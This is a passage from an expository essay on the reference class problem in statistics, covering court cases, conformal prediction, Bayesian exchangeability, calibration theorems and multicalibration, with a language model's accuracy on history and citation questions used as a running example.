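Judges have to decide cases before anyone finds a general method for choosing the right reference class. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) gives the example of a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants her earlier risk to look low, so she proposes women under fifty with no family history of cancer as the reference class. The defendant points out that she smokes, which would put her in a higher-risk class. Both classes are plausible, so the jury won't be able to choose between them by intuition.

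Cheng argues that this is the same problem as fitting a curve to data. A very wiggly curve can pass through every point, but it follows the noise as well as the pattern and so predicts new points badly. A straight line may miss the pattern. Very narrow reference classes are like wiggly curves, and very broad ones are like straight lines. Statisticians already have criteria that balance fit against complexity, and Cheng proposes that courts use them to compare classes. One is Akaike's information criterion,

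AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where *k* is the number of quantities that we fit to the data and L is the probability of the data under the fitted model. A lower score is better.

For the 200 history questions, a model with a single rate of 0.90 has an AIC of 132.0. A model with one rate for coins (0.25) and another for everything else (179 of 196, or 0.91) has an AIC of 124.1. So a court using this criterion would side with the party that proposed Byzantine coins as a separate class. This seems sensible, because if the true rate on coins were 0.90, the chance of getting at most one of four right would be about 0.4%.

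However, this calculation assumes that someone proposed the class before seeing the answers. Suppose the 200 questions cover fifty topics with four questions each, and the model's true rate is 0.90 on every topic. The chance that it gets at most one question right on at least one topic is about 17%. A lawyer who is free to search the topics could therefore find one that looks as bad as "Byzantine coins" even though the model is no worse on it, and AIC does not penalize the search.

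Cheng admits that the method can't find the single best class, because nobody knows how to find the single best model of anything. But a court only has to decide which party's class is better. The method therefore suits a court better than it suits a patient or a forecaster, who has no opposing party to narrow the options to two.

Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, agrees that Cheng's approach is workable but doubts that counting parameters has a firm theoretical basis. Other methods, which require only that a curve be smooth, predict about as well. Franklin suggests finding the features that correlate with the outcome and using the class of cases that share all of them. He applies this to Charles Shonubi, a drug smuggler whose sentence depended on how much heroin he had carried through New York's Kennedy Airport on seven earlier trips.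 The court's estimate used the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers at the airport in the same period. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but we have no reason to think that this affects how much heroin a smuggler carries.

Franklin's method needs enough cases that share all the relevant features. When no such cases exist and the wider classes conflict, as they did for Venn's consumptive Englishman, Franklin says the problem "unfortunately is unsolved".

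### Conformal prediction

A more ambitious idea than the rules so far is to avoid picking a class, by finding a method that is reliable for each individual whatever the data are like. Statisticians have proved fairly exact results about how far this is possible.

They start from *conformal prediction*, a way of putting error bars around the predictions of any model. Suppose that a doctor wants to tell patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The simplest version works as follows:

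1. Fit any model to some of the past patients.
2. Use the model to predict the results of the remaining past patients, say 99 of them, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest. Say it is 6 points.
4. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus 6 points.

This range has at least a 95% probability of containing the new patient's true result. The argument requires only *exchangeability*, the judgement that the order or identity of cases doesn't affect one's probabilities for them. If the new patient is exchangeable with the 99, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the hundred errors, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This holds even if the model is bad, though its larger errors make the ranges wider.

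But the 95% is an average over patients, so it may not hold for a 22-year-old. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that the doctor's ranges might be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for everyone else. If one patient in twenty is under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all of them, right for all the others, and still be right 95% of the time.

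### Guarantees for groups and individuals

The 22-year-old wants a range that is right 95% of the time for patients with exactly her characteristics. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. A method that guarantees it for every possible distribution must give ranges of infinite average width for almost every patient whose exact characteristics have zero probability of recurring. When those characteristics include a continuous measurement such as weight, this means almost every patient.

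Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be enough, such as 95% coverage only within groups that make up at least a share δ of the population (say, a tenth). A crude way to get this is to use ranges that are right 99.5% of the time overall. Even if all the errors fell within one group containing a tenth of the patients, the error rate there would be at most 0.5%/10%, or 5%. But 99.5% ranges can be much wider than 95% ranges.

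They proved that no method can do essentially better. Write α for the permitted error rate, and L(1 − a) for the smallest average width that would achieve an overall coverage of 1 − a if we knew the true distribution. When exact cases never recur, any method that gives the guarantee for all groups of size δ or more, and for all distributions, has an average width of at least the smallest value of

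(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ)

for *c* between 0 and 1. With c = 1, this is the width of the crude method. Smaller values of *c* correspond to a variant that uses even wider ranges and sometimes, at random, reports no range at all.

The pessimistic result depends on demanding coverage for *every* large group, including groups that nobody would think of. The prospects are much better if we list the groups in advance. Barber and colleagues give a method that works even when the groups overlap. It finds every listed group to which the patient belongs, calculates the cut-off for errors within each, and uses the largest. The resulting ranges can be close to the best of their kind if the list is simple compared with the number of past cases, *n*. But if the list is so rich that it can pick out every subset of almost any 2*n* + 2 points, the pessimistic result returns for a slightly stronger version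 of the guarantee. So a frequentist can satisfy many reference classes at once, but someone must still choose which classes to list.

Researchers have continued to look for compromises. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes several, which either weaken the guarantee or add an assumption, for example that the errors follow a mixture of distributions.

### Probabilities from yes-or-no outcomes

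Conformal prediction doesn't help much when the outcome is only whether a language model's answer is right or wrong. If the model has a 90% chance of being right on each question, the only prediction at least 95% likely to be correct is "right or wrong", which covers both outcomes. We would rather have a range for the probability that the answer is right.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied methods that produce such ranges from yes-or-no outcomes. The range must contain a new case's true probability at least 95% of the time. This requirement is fairly weak in that it only has to hold on average over new cases, but it must hold for every possible distribution. Barber proved that if exact cases never recur, any such range must also contain the *outcome*, coded 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. The range therefore has to reach 0 or 1 in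 most cases, so it can't be a narrow band around 0.90.

She also worked out that the average width of a 95% range is at least 0.95 if every case has a true probability of 0.5, and at least 0.75 if every case has a true probability of 0.9. These figures do not depend on the sample size. Even if we checked a billion answers and found that 90% were right in every class we tried, we could not give a narrow range for the probability that the next answer is right without making an assumption.

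The proof relies on the fact that we never see the same case twice. Compare two worlds. In the first, the model has a 0.9 chance of being right on each question. In the second, the model is certain to be right on about 90% of questions and certain to be wrong on the rest. If we see each question only once, both worlds produce the same kind of data, a patternless string of results of which about 90% are right. A method that works for every distribution has to work in the second world, where each question's true probability equals its outcome, 0 or 1. Since the data look the same in both worlds, the method's ranges must contain the outcome just as often in the first.

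The figure of 0.75 comes from a third world that looks the same as the first two. In it, 80% of questions have a true probability of 1, and the true probabilities of the other 20% are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average is still 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A 95% range can miss the true probability for at most 5% of questions, which is a quarter of that 20%. So even if all the misses fall among the 20%, the range must include the true probability for three quarters of them. Since nothing shows where each true probability lies between 0 and 1, the range needs an average width of at least 0.75 for these questions.

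Repeated cases let us tell the two worlds apart. If we ask the same question twice, the two results differ 18% of the time in the first world and never in the second. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, found how much repetition we need. Suppose there are *M* equally common cases and we sample *n* of them. If *M* is much larger than n², hardly any case appears twice and the ranges can't shrink toward zero. If *M* is much smaller, they can, and the smallest possible width is roughly proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). With a thousand observations, the dividing line is around a million distinct cases. So the ranges can become narrow even if we have never seen most of the cases, provided that our initial guess at the probabilities is good. A few repeats are enough to check whether the guess is accurate on average.

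The other approach is to assume that similar cases have similar probabilities, so that we can estimate the rate for a case from its neighbors. Barber notes that under a standard assumption of this kind, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2 + d)), where *n* is the number of cases and *d* is the number of features that describe each one. With ten features, we would need about 4,000 times as many cases to halve the error. We would also need a measure of similarity, so we would have to decide, for example, whether a question about a Byzantine coin is closer to one about a Roman coin or to one about a Byzantine emperor.

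## How do Bayesians combine competing classes?

A Bayesian can combine the language model's record on history with its record on Byzantine coins. She can start from the history rate and adjust it using the four coin questions. The size of the adjustment should depend on how alike she thinks history topics are. Bayesians express such judgements through exchangeability, the assumption behind conformal prediction mentioned above.

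### Exchangeability in place of a class

Suppose a forecaster is about to see a string of right and wrong answers. The answers are exchangeable for her if she gives the same probability to every ordering of the same number of right and wrong answers. For example, "right, right, wrong" is then as probable as "wrong, right, right". She needn't think the answers are independent, and ten right answers in a row may well make her expect an eleventh.

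In the 1930s the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved what this judgement commits her to. If she would regard the answers as exchangeable however long the string, she must assign probabilities as if each answer had the same unknown chance θ of being right, independently of the others. Her probability for a particular string with *r* right answers out of *n* is

∫ θ^r (1 − θ)^(n − r) dF(θ),

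where F is her *prior*, the distribution of her credence over the possible values of θ before she sees any answers. As the string grows, her probability for the next answer approaches the share of right answers so far, unless her prior excludes rates near that share. Fortini and Petrone (2024) review a tradition, going back to de Finetti, of building statistical methods directly from such predictions.

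Exchangeability serves the same purpose as a reference class. Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, describe inference as reasoning from a sample to a new individual, which we can do if we judge the individual exchangeable with the sample. We can also judge exchangeability within groups, for example by treating male patients as exchangeable with one another but not with female patients. This is close to Fisher's idea of a recognizable subset.

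Lindley and Novick show how much depends on the judgement with a table of 80 patients:

| | Treated, recovered | Untreated, recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The treatment looks better for patients as a whole, but worse for men and worse for women. This is Simpson's paradox, and it arises here because the doctor treated mostly men, who recover more often anyway. For a new patient, even one whose sex we don't know, we should prefer no treatment. If new patients are equally likely to be men or women, 40% would recover with the treatment and 50% without it.

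Lindley and Novick then keep the numbers but change the story. The treated patients become a white variety of plant and the untreated ones a black variety, recovery becomes a high yield, and men and women become tall and short plants. Now we should plant the white variety and expect a high yield 50% of the time. A plant's height develops after we choose the variety, and perhaps because of it, so we have no reason to compare only plants of the same height. We need the classes by sex for the patients but the whole class for the plants, and the reason for the difference is causal. According to *The Role of Exchangeability in Causal Inference* (2020), Lindley and Novick suggested this connection to causation but did not pursue it.

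Exchangeable cases needn't be alike. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to treating schools as exchangeable because records showed that they differ widely. The blog post *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) argues that he confused "exchangeable" with "identical". Schools can differ a great deal and still be exchangeable for someone who can't tell beforehand which ones are better. Someone who can tell from earlier test results, for example, can add those results to the model.

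A reader commenting on the post calls exchangeability a choice of which information to use. If all we know about a medical trial is that it comes from a certain database, it is exchangeable for us with every trial there. Once we learn that it is a phase 2 trial, it is exchangeable only with the other phase 2 trials. This seems right, but it also describes choosing a reference class well.

### Borrowing strength

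Let θ now be the language model's true rate on Byzantine coins. Suppose we regard coins as exchangeable with other history topics, whose true rates vary around 0.90. A convenient prior for θ is a beta distribution with mean 0.9 and strength *m*. It has the same effect as having already seen *m* coin questions, of which the model got 90% right. After one right answer in four, our estimate is

(0.9m + 1)/(m + 4) = [m/(m + 4)] × 0.90 + [4/(m + 4)] × 0.25.

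This is a weighted average of the history rate and the coin rate. The estimate depends heavily on *m*:

| Prior strength *m* | Assumed spread of true rates across topics | Estimate for coins | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

(The spread and the uncertainty are standard deviations.) At *m* = 0 the estimate would be 0.25, and as *m* grows it approaches 0.90. The Bayesian can therefore use any value between the frequentist's two candidates. Statisticians call such a model *hierarchical* because it has one level for the answers within a topic and another for the topics. They say that the narrow class "borrows strength" from the broad one.

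One advantage of the Bayesian method over the frequentist rules is that small changes in the data have small effects on the estimate. Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision*, criticizes Kyburg's approach for lacking this property. Suppose the rate in a narrow class lies between 0.20 and 0.60, and the rate in the broad class is exactly 0.20. The broad rate fits inside the narrow range, so Kyburg's approach gives 0.20. If the broad rate is 0.19 instead, it no longer fits, and the answer becomes the whole range from 0.20 to 0.60. Under the Bayesian method, with a prior worth ten observations, lowering the history rate by one percentage point lowers the estimate for coins by less than one percentage point.

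But instead of choosing a class, we now have to choose how strong the prior should be. Three people who agree about all 200 answers can still put the probability of a right answer about coins at 0.47, 0.71 and 0.85 if their priors differ in strength. The person with the strongest prior will also be the most certain of her estimate, although all three have seen the same four coin questions.

### Estimating the prior strength

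Choosing a value for *m*, unlike simply preferring one class, means making an assumption about how much the true rates differ from topic to topic. We can check that assumption if we have results for many sibling topics.

Suppose again that the 200 questions cover fifty topics with four questions each. If the true rate were 0.90 on every topic, the number of wrong answers per topic would have a variance of 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. If the true rates follow a beta distribution of strength *m*, the variance rises to

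0.36 × (m + 4)/(m + 1).

So we can measure the variance and solve for *m*. Here are two possible sets of results, each with 180 right answers out of 200 and one out of four on coins:

| | Topics with 0 wrong | 1 wrong | 2 wrong | 3 wrong | Variance | *m* | Estimate for coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 35 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0.48 | 8 | 0.68 |
| Set B | 39 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.72 | 2 | 0.47 |

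In Set B, the language model did as badly on two other topics as it did on coins. This makes it more plausible that the model has real weak spots and that coins are one of them, even though the questions on those two topics have nothing to do with coins.

Even with fifty topics, *m* remains quite uncertain. If every topic had a true rate of 0.90, chance alone would typically move the variance by about 0.09 in either direction, so the 0.48 in Set A is only weak evidence that the topics differ at all. A thorough Bayesian would also put a prior on *m* and average over its possible values.

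We can't use this method without results from sibling topics. Suppose we know only that the language model got one of four coin questions right and 179 of the other 196, with no breakdown by topic. One topic's result is too little to estimate how much rates vary between topics. The four coin answers are about 2.5 times as probable if *m* is 2 as if it is 10, but this is weak evidence and would hardly change the mind of someone with a good reason to think that the topics are similar. If we had no coin answers, the estimate would be 0.90 for every value of *m*, so it would depend entirely on our choice of history as the broader class.

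Similarity matters when we combine estimates, though a famous result seems to show otherwise. Charles Stein and Willard James proved that when we estimate three or more quantities from noisy measurements, we can lower the expected total squared error by pulling the estimates toward a common value, even if the quantities are unrelated. Herbert Robbins had imagined such a collection, with observations on a butterfly in Ecuador, an oyster in Maryland and the temperature of a star. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* explains that unrelated quantities will usually lie far apart, so the estimated variation between them will be large and we will hardly pull them together. The guarantee also covers only the total error, so an individual estimate, such as the one for the oyster, may get worse.

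### Which siblings?

Byzantine coins are a history topic, but they are also a coin topic and a Byzantine topic. Suppose the language model gets 50% of questions right on coins from other periods and 95% on other Byzantine subjects. With a prior worth ten observations, the estimate is 0.43 if we group Byzantine coins with other coins and 0.75 if we group them with other Byzantine subjects. With enough topics of each kind, we could estimate *m* for both families, but we would still have to choose one family or find a way to combine them.

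Thorn sets the prior automatically. When we don't know the rate in a narrow class, he treats the class as an arbitrary one of all the subsets of the broad class that are the same size. Wallmann calls this a *meta* direct inference, because it puts the reference class into a reference class. Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions about Byzantine coins. If we drew 1,000 history questions at random from a very large stock, the true rate among them would nearly always be within two points of 0.90. Treating the coin questions as such a draw gives us a prior worth about 1,000 observations, so we would still estimate 0.90 after seeing one right answer in four.

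Wallmann objects that Thorn's distribution does not match real-world frequencies, and proposes a "natural distribution" to replace it. The objection seems right in this case, because the questions in a topic are not drawn at random. Questions about Byzantine coins depend on many of the same facts, so a language model that lacks those facts will get many of the questions wrong. But to say how much a model's accuracy varies across real topics, we have to specify which topics we mean.

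A Bayesian can also use overlapping classes together, provided she makes an assumption about how they interact. Take Alfred at the rodeo, in the version where eleven of the 1,000 spectators paid. Assume that scouts are no more likely than others to be Canadian, both among those who paid and among those who didn't. Then we can multiply the odds:

1. The odds that a spectator did not pay are 989 to 11, or about 90 to 1.
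2. Nine of the eleven payers were scouts, compared with one of the 989 non-payers, so learning that Alfred was a scout divides the odds by about 809.
3. Two of the eleven payers were Canadians, compared with one of the 989 non-payers, so learning that he is Canadian divides them by about 180.

The odds of non-payment are now about 1 to 1,600, a probability of 0.0006. This is far below all three of Alfred's base rates, as it should be if being a scout and being Canadian are separate pieces of evidence that he paid. But the table of base rates would be the same if the eleven payers were nine scouts who weren't Canadian and two Canadians who weren't scouts. Alfred, who is both, could not then be one of them, so the probability that he did not pay would be 1.

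### When we know the chances

The examples so far start from observed frequencies. Suppose instead that we know the objective chance of an event. In 1980 the philosopher David Lewis proposed the *Principal Principle*, on which our credence should equal the chance:

P(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x,

where E is any other evidence that is *admissible*. Roughly, evidence is admissible if it bears on the event only by bearing on its chance. The results of earlier coin tosses are admissible evidence about the next toss, but a reliable report of how it landed isn't. As *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) points out, Lewis notoriously gave no precise definition. Philosophers still use such principles routinely, although Williamson (2022), in *Bayesianism from a philosophical perspective and its application to medicine*, finds that Bayesian statisticians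 have diverged from them on this point.

Without a precise definition, the reference class problem comes back as a question about which evidence is admissible. Say that the chance of dying before 75 is 20% for healthy men of fifty, 40% for those who smoke and 15% for those who don't. Chuck is a healthy man of fifty, and a smell of tobacco makes us 70% sure that he smokes. By the probability calculus, our credence that he will die before 75 should be

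0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.325.

Our credence for Chuck should stay at 20% only if we are exactly 20% sure that he smokes, because one in five men in the broad class do. So the chance for the broad class is the right credence for Chuck only if our views about him are the same as those we would have about any other member.

In 2018 Christian Wallmann and James Hawthorne pressed this difficulty by pointing out that we can depart from the 20% without evidence, since a mere hunch that Chuck smokes has the same effect as the smell. We could rule out such hunches by requiring people to match their credence that Chuck smokes to the share of smokers until they have evidence. Or we could stop applying the broad chance as soon as we have a chance for a narrower class. Hawthorne finds this acceptable. Wallmann thinks it implausible that a figure for smokers should undo the inference when we haven't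 established that Chuck smokes, and concludes that Bayesians have the wrong account of direct inference.

They also found evidence that looks harmless but changes our credence in an event with a known chance. Maria is watching a dice game in which the chance of a seven is 1/6. She thinks there is a 10% chance that John will buy her dinner, regardless of the throw. John tells her that he will buy dinner if, and only if, the next throw is a seven. The only remaining possibilities are a seven with dinner and no seven without dinner. Before he spoke, their probabilities were 1/6 × 0.1 = 0.017 and 5/6 × 0.9 = 0.75. Her credence in a seven apparently falls to 0.017/0.767, or about 0.02.

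It would stay at 1/6 only if she had been exactly 50% sure of dinner. In *The Principal Principle Implies the Principle of Indifference*, Hawthorne, Landes and colleagues argue more generally that anyone who accepts Lewis's principle must also accept a version of the principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to possibilities when the evidence doesn't favor any of them. If they are right, Bayesians can't follow known chances and otherwise leave people free to choose their priors.

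Wallmann and Hawthorne themselves discuss a fairly good reply to Maria's case. John would presumably have made the same promise however the dice were about to fall, so hearing it tells her nothing about them. She should keep 1/6 for the seven and raise her credence in dinner to 1/6. If instead the dice have already landed, and a friend who knows the result tells her only that either both things happened or neither did, 0.02 seems correct. So whether a statement is admissible can depend on how we learned it. *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* (2020) shows that evidence that upsets direct inferences is also common in ordinary probability models, and that a more elaborate framework for probabilities of probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty.

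### Expecting to be calibrated

Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) proves a theorem that complicates a hope a Bayesian might have, that her record will eventually show whether she judged similarity well. The theorem concerns a forecaster who gives a probability of rain every day, knowing what happened on all the days before. If her credences obey the probability calculus, she must be certain that, over any endless series of days chosen using only information available before each one, her average forecast and the share of days with rain will converge. Kadane and Lichtenstein's *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) adds that a forecaster who doesn't learn the outcomes along the way need not always expect this.

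Dawid's theorem concerns what the forecaster expects, so her forecasts may still be badly wrong. Suppose that each day she names a temperature and gives tomorrow's maximum a 50% chance of exceeding it, but over many years the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. According to her own credences, the results were independent tosses of a fair coin and she has had an extremely unlikely run of luck. If she corrects tomorrow's 50% to 80%, she contradicts her earlier credences. Dawid found this hard to accept, since no sensible forecaster is certain of her own calibration.

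Joseph Kadane replied that Dawid was asking too much of coherence, which allows even very strange credences. He also noted that the theorem assumes a forecaster who has decided in advance how she would respond to all possible data, including future discoveries in meteorology. Nobody can do this, so it is easier to excuse a real forecaster who changes her mind, but this doesn't help her decide when to do so.

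The problem is especially clear for a forecaster who treats all days as exchangeable. If it rains every other day, as in the earlier example, her forecasts settle near 50%. Her prior gave this alternating pattern no probability, so she will never discover it by updating.

Dawid thought it doubtful but not impossible that some prior could adapt to any weather. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. For any prior, suppose that the weather depends on the resulting forecasts as follows. After a forecast *x* of at most 50%, it rains with probability *x* + 1/2. After a higher forecast, it rains with probability 1 − *x*. It then rains on about 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on about 30% of those with a forecast of 70%. No forecast that the forecaster repeats indefinitely matches the frequency of rain on the days she gives it. This is consistent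 with Dawid's theorem, because she gives such weather a probability of zero.

Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, so Oakes's result is no reason to distrust any particular forecaster. But it means a Bayesian must make assumptions about the world to actually be calibrated, just as Barber's frequentist had to make them to give narrow ranges.

Dawid advised treating our credences like the output of a statistical system, and modifying or replacing them when they conflict with the record. He admitted that this is incoherent and may not even improve our calibration, but it is hard to see what else a Bayesian could do if she has misjudged which cases are similar. Unlike a frequentist, she doesn't have to choose a single class, and with enough sibling classes she can estimate how much weight each should get. But she has to decide which cases to treat as exchangeable before she can learn anything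 from them, and she can only find out that she decided badly if she has enough outcomes to check her forecasts on classes that her model doesn't distinguish.

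## What does multicalibration guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Computer scientists have developed a method for checking forecasts on particular classes and correcting them. They list many classes, which may overlap, rather than choosing one for each case, and adjust the forecasts until they match the outcomes in all the classes at once.

### Two ways to match a class

Multicalibration comes from research on discrimination. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a lender whose algorithm assigns everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the forecasts are calibrated for the community. But the lender will turn down members who could easily repay, even if it could have identified them from its own data.

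We can ask forecasts to match a class in a weaker or a stronger sense. Forecasts are *consistent* on a class S, up to a tolerance α, if

|average forecast in S − share of S in which the outcome occurred| ≤ α.

Consistency on a class S only requires the average forecast to be right. Suppose every member of S has a probability of 1/2, and a forecaster gives 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. The average forecast is right, but every individual forecast is wrong. Researchers call forecasts *multiaccurate* when they are consistent on every class in a list.

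*Multicalibration* is the stronger condition. We take the members of S who received a particular forecast *v*, and require that

|v − share of those members for whom the outcome occurred| ≤ α

for every forecast *v* and every class S on the list. (The definition allows exceptions for a small part of each class, since very few members may have received a given forecast.) It resembles the hardest of Dawid's checks, but it needs only a finite list of classes and a finite amount of data.

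### Correcting one hundred answers

Suppose a language model answers 50 geography questions and 50 requests for a citation, and gives every answer a confidence score of 0.8. It gets 48 of the geography answers and 32 of the citations right. Since 80 of the 100 answers are right, the scores are perfectly calibrated overall. But the model's accuracy is 0.96 on geography and 0.64 on citations, so the scores are not calibrated on either class.

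The obvious correction is to add the gap to every score in the class. Scores for geography answers rise from 0.80 to 0.96, and scores for citations fall from 0.80 to 0.64. The Brier score falls from 0.160 to 0.134.

Now we add a third class, long answers, which overlaps with both. It contains ten geography answers, of which nine are right, and thirty citations, of which fifteen are right. The average corrected score for these 40 answers is 0.72, but only 24 of them, or 0.60, are right, so we subtract 0.12 from each score. This corrects the average for long answers, but it lowers the average for geography to 0.936 and the average for citations to 0.568, and both need to go back up.

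If we keep going until every class is within 0.02 of its rate, the corrections run as follows:

| Step | Class | Change in scores | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Geography; citations | +0.16; −0.16 | 0.1344 |
| 2 | Long answers | −0.12 | 0.1286 |
| 3 | Geography; citations | +0.024; +0.072 | 0.1258 |
| 4 | Long answers | −0.06 | 0.1243 |
| 5 | Citations | +0.036 | 0.1237 |
| 6 | Long answers | −0.027 | 0.1234 |

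At this point all three averages are close enough and the loop stops. However, the scores are not equally good everywhere:

| Answers | Right | Rate | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short geography | 39 of 40 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Long geography | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Short citations | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Long citations | 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

We subtracted the same amount from the confidence of every long answer, although most of the problems came from citations. This correction was too large for long geography answers.

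Multicalibration would not allow this. Nine of the ten geography answers with a forecast of 0.78 were right, so the forecast is too low for them. The algorithm for full multicalibration makes the same kind of correction as before, but applies it only to members of a class that share a forecast. If we ran it on these answers with no tolerance, the forecast for each of the four groups would become that group's own rate of correct answers, and the Brier score would be 0.119.

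We may not want this, because the trade-off between relevance and robustness remains. A rate of 0.90 from ten answers has a standard error of about 0.09, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.90 could easily be chance.

### Why the corrections stop

It isn't obvious that the loop should ever end, since each correction can undo earlier ones. It ends because every correction lowers the Brier score. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, give the exact amount:

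fall in Brier score = (share of cases in the class) × (gap)².

The proof takes only a few lines. If we add Δ to a forecast *f*, its squared error changes from (f − y)² to (f + Δ − y)², where *y* is the outcome. Averaged over the class, the improvement is

2Δ × (average of y − f) − Δ².

We set Δ to the gap, the average of y − f, so the average improvement within the class is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². Nothing changes outside the class, so the improvement over all cases is Δ² times the class's share of them. For example, the first correction to the long answers lowered the Brier score by 0.4 × 0.12², or about 0.006.

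The Brier score can't fall below zero, so there is a limit to how often this can happen. If every class contains at least a share γ of the cases, and we correct only gaps larger than α, each correction lowers the score by more than γα². Starting from a Brier score of B, we can therefore make fewer than

B / (γα²)

corrections. For the hundred answers, the limit is 0.16 / (0.4 × 0.02²) = 1,000. We needed eight.

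The same argument shows that the correction doesn't reduce accuracy, at least on the data used to make it. This is unusual among fairness requirements, many of which force a lender or a hospital to accept worse predictions. But the corrected model is more complex than the original, as *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out.

### How many classes, and how much data?

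So far we have matched the outcomes we already had. We want the forecasts to match on new cases as well, and for that we need enough data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a sample of roughly

log(number of classes) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

is enough for multicalibration. The number of classes enters only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand classes to a million merely doubles the requirement. Precision is much more expensive, since halving α multiplies it by about 45. Researchers have since improved on this. According to Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, the best possible methods need a sample that grows as 1/ε³, where ε is a slightly different measure of the error. Halving ε then takes about eight times as much data.

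One difficulty is that the algorithm reuses the same data. Each correction changes which cases share a forecast, so the next question depends on the earlier answers. After enough of these questions, the algorithm will start correcting for accidents of the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues borrow a remedy from research on privacy. The algorithm submits its current average forecast for a group of cases. If the average is close to the observed rate, the algorithm receives only a confirmation. Otherwise, it receives a noisy estimate of the rate. There can't be many of these estimates, because each one leads to a correction, and the confirmations reveal very little about the sample.

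This helps when the lawyer searches fifty topics for one on which a language model did badly. The extra data needed to allow for such a search grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, and we can collect it in advance.

But we can't put every class on the list. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) observe in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that for nearly any imperfect model we can construct a class on which it fails, such as the cases it gets wrong. The model would have to predict perfectly to be multicalibrated on that class and its complement.

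Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require a match only on classes that someone could have identified beforehand from the available data with limited computation, such as all classes defined by combining four attributes. They illustrate the restriction with forecasts for ten winter days in two cities, made a year ahead. The forecaster gives every day an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that her sunny days got a much gloomier forecast than B's, though they were just as sunny. The forecast was gloomier because nobody could have picked out the sunny days in advance.

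This restriction seems right to me, but it leaves the reference class problem partly unsolved, because someone still has to decide which attributes to record and which combinations to check. If a lender records only whether an applicant belongs to the community, it can't identify the members who can repay, whichever classes it checks.

### Does the correction improve on ordinary training?

A developer who wants multicalibrated forecasts normally trains a model on some of the data and keeps the rest for correcting it. Training on all the data and skipping the correction would be simpler, and there is some theoretical support for doing so. If a large neural network minimized its squared error, no simple correction could improve it, and we have seen that a gap on any class allows such a correction. But real training doesn't reach the minimum, and Globus-Harris and Livni Navon point out that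 the theory doesn't identify the classes for which a given network will be multicalibrated.

Hansen and colleagues studied the question on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They ran correction algorithms more than 45,000 times, with many different settings, and measured the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group.

On the five tabular datasets, such as census and credit records, simple neural networks were usually about as good without the correction, which reduced the worst group's error by at most 0.01 on most of them. The exception was mortgage applications, where the reduction was between 0.03 and 0.07. Cruder models, such as naive Bayes, improved by 0.05 or more, but much of that improvement could also be achieved with *isotonic regression*, an older method that adjusts all the forecasts by a single rising curve and ignores groups.

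The correction did better on images and text, where it reduced the worst group's error in five cases out of six. The largest improvement, from 0.07 to 0.02, was for a model that classifies images of tissue. But even on these data, it did not always beat isotonic regression. For a small language model that detects toxic comments, the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.043, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.032. For a model that classifies Amazon reviews, the original algorithm's error was 0.047, compared with 0.078 for isotonic regression, but the share of reviews it classified correctly fell from 86.7% to 84.8%.

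Accuracy can fall even though each correction lowers the Brier score, partly because data kept back for the correction is no longer available for training. On the mortgage applications, results for the worst group were best when Hansen and colleagues kept back 40% of the data, but the model was most accurate when they kept back only 10%. The difference in accuracy was about two percentage points.

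*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer algorithm that has had better results and that Meta uses on hundreds of its models. The user lists features, such as age and country, but no groups. The algorithm fits a collection of small decision trees that predict the outcome from those features and the model's forecast. Because a tree can split the cases by both, it can find groups such as "young users with a forecast above 0.7". The algorithm uses the trees to correct the forecasts, then repeats the process with the corrected forecasts until another round no longer improves them when tested on data it has set aside.

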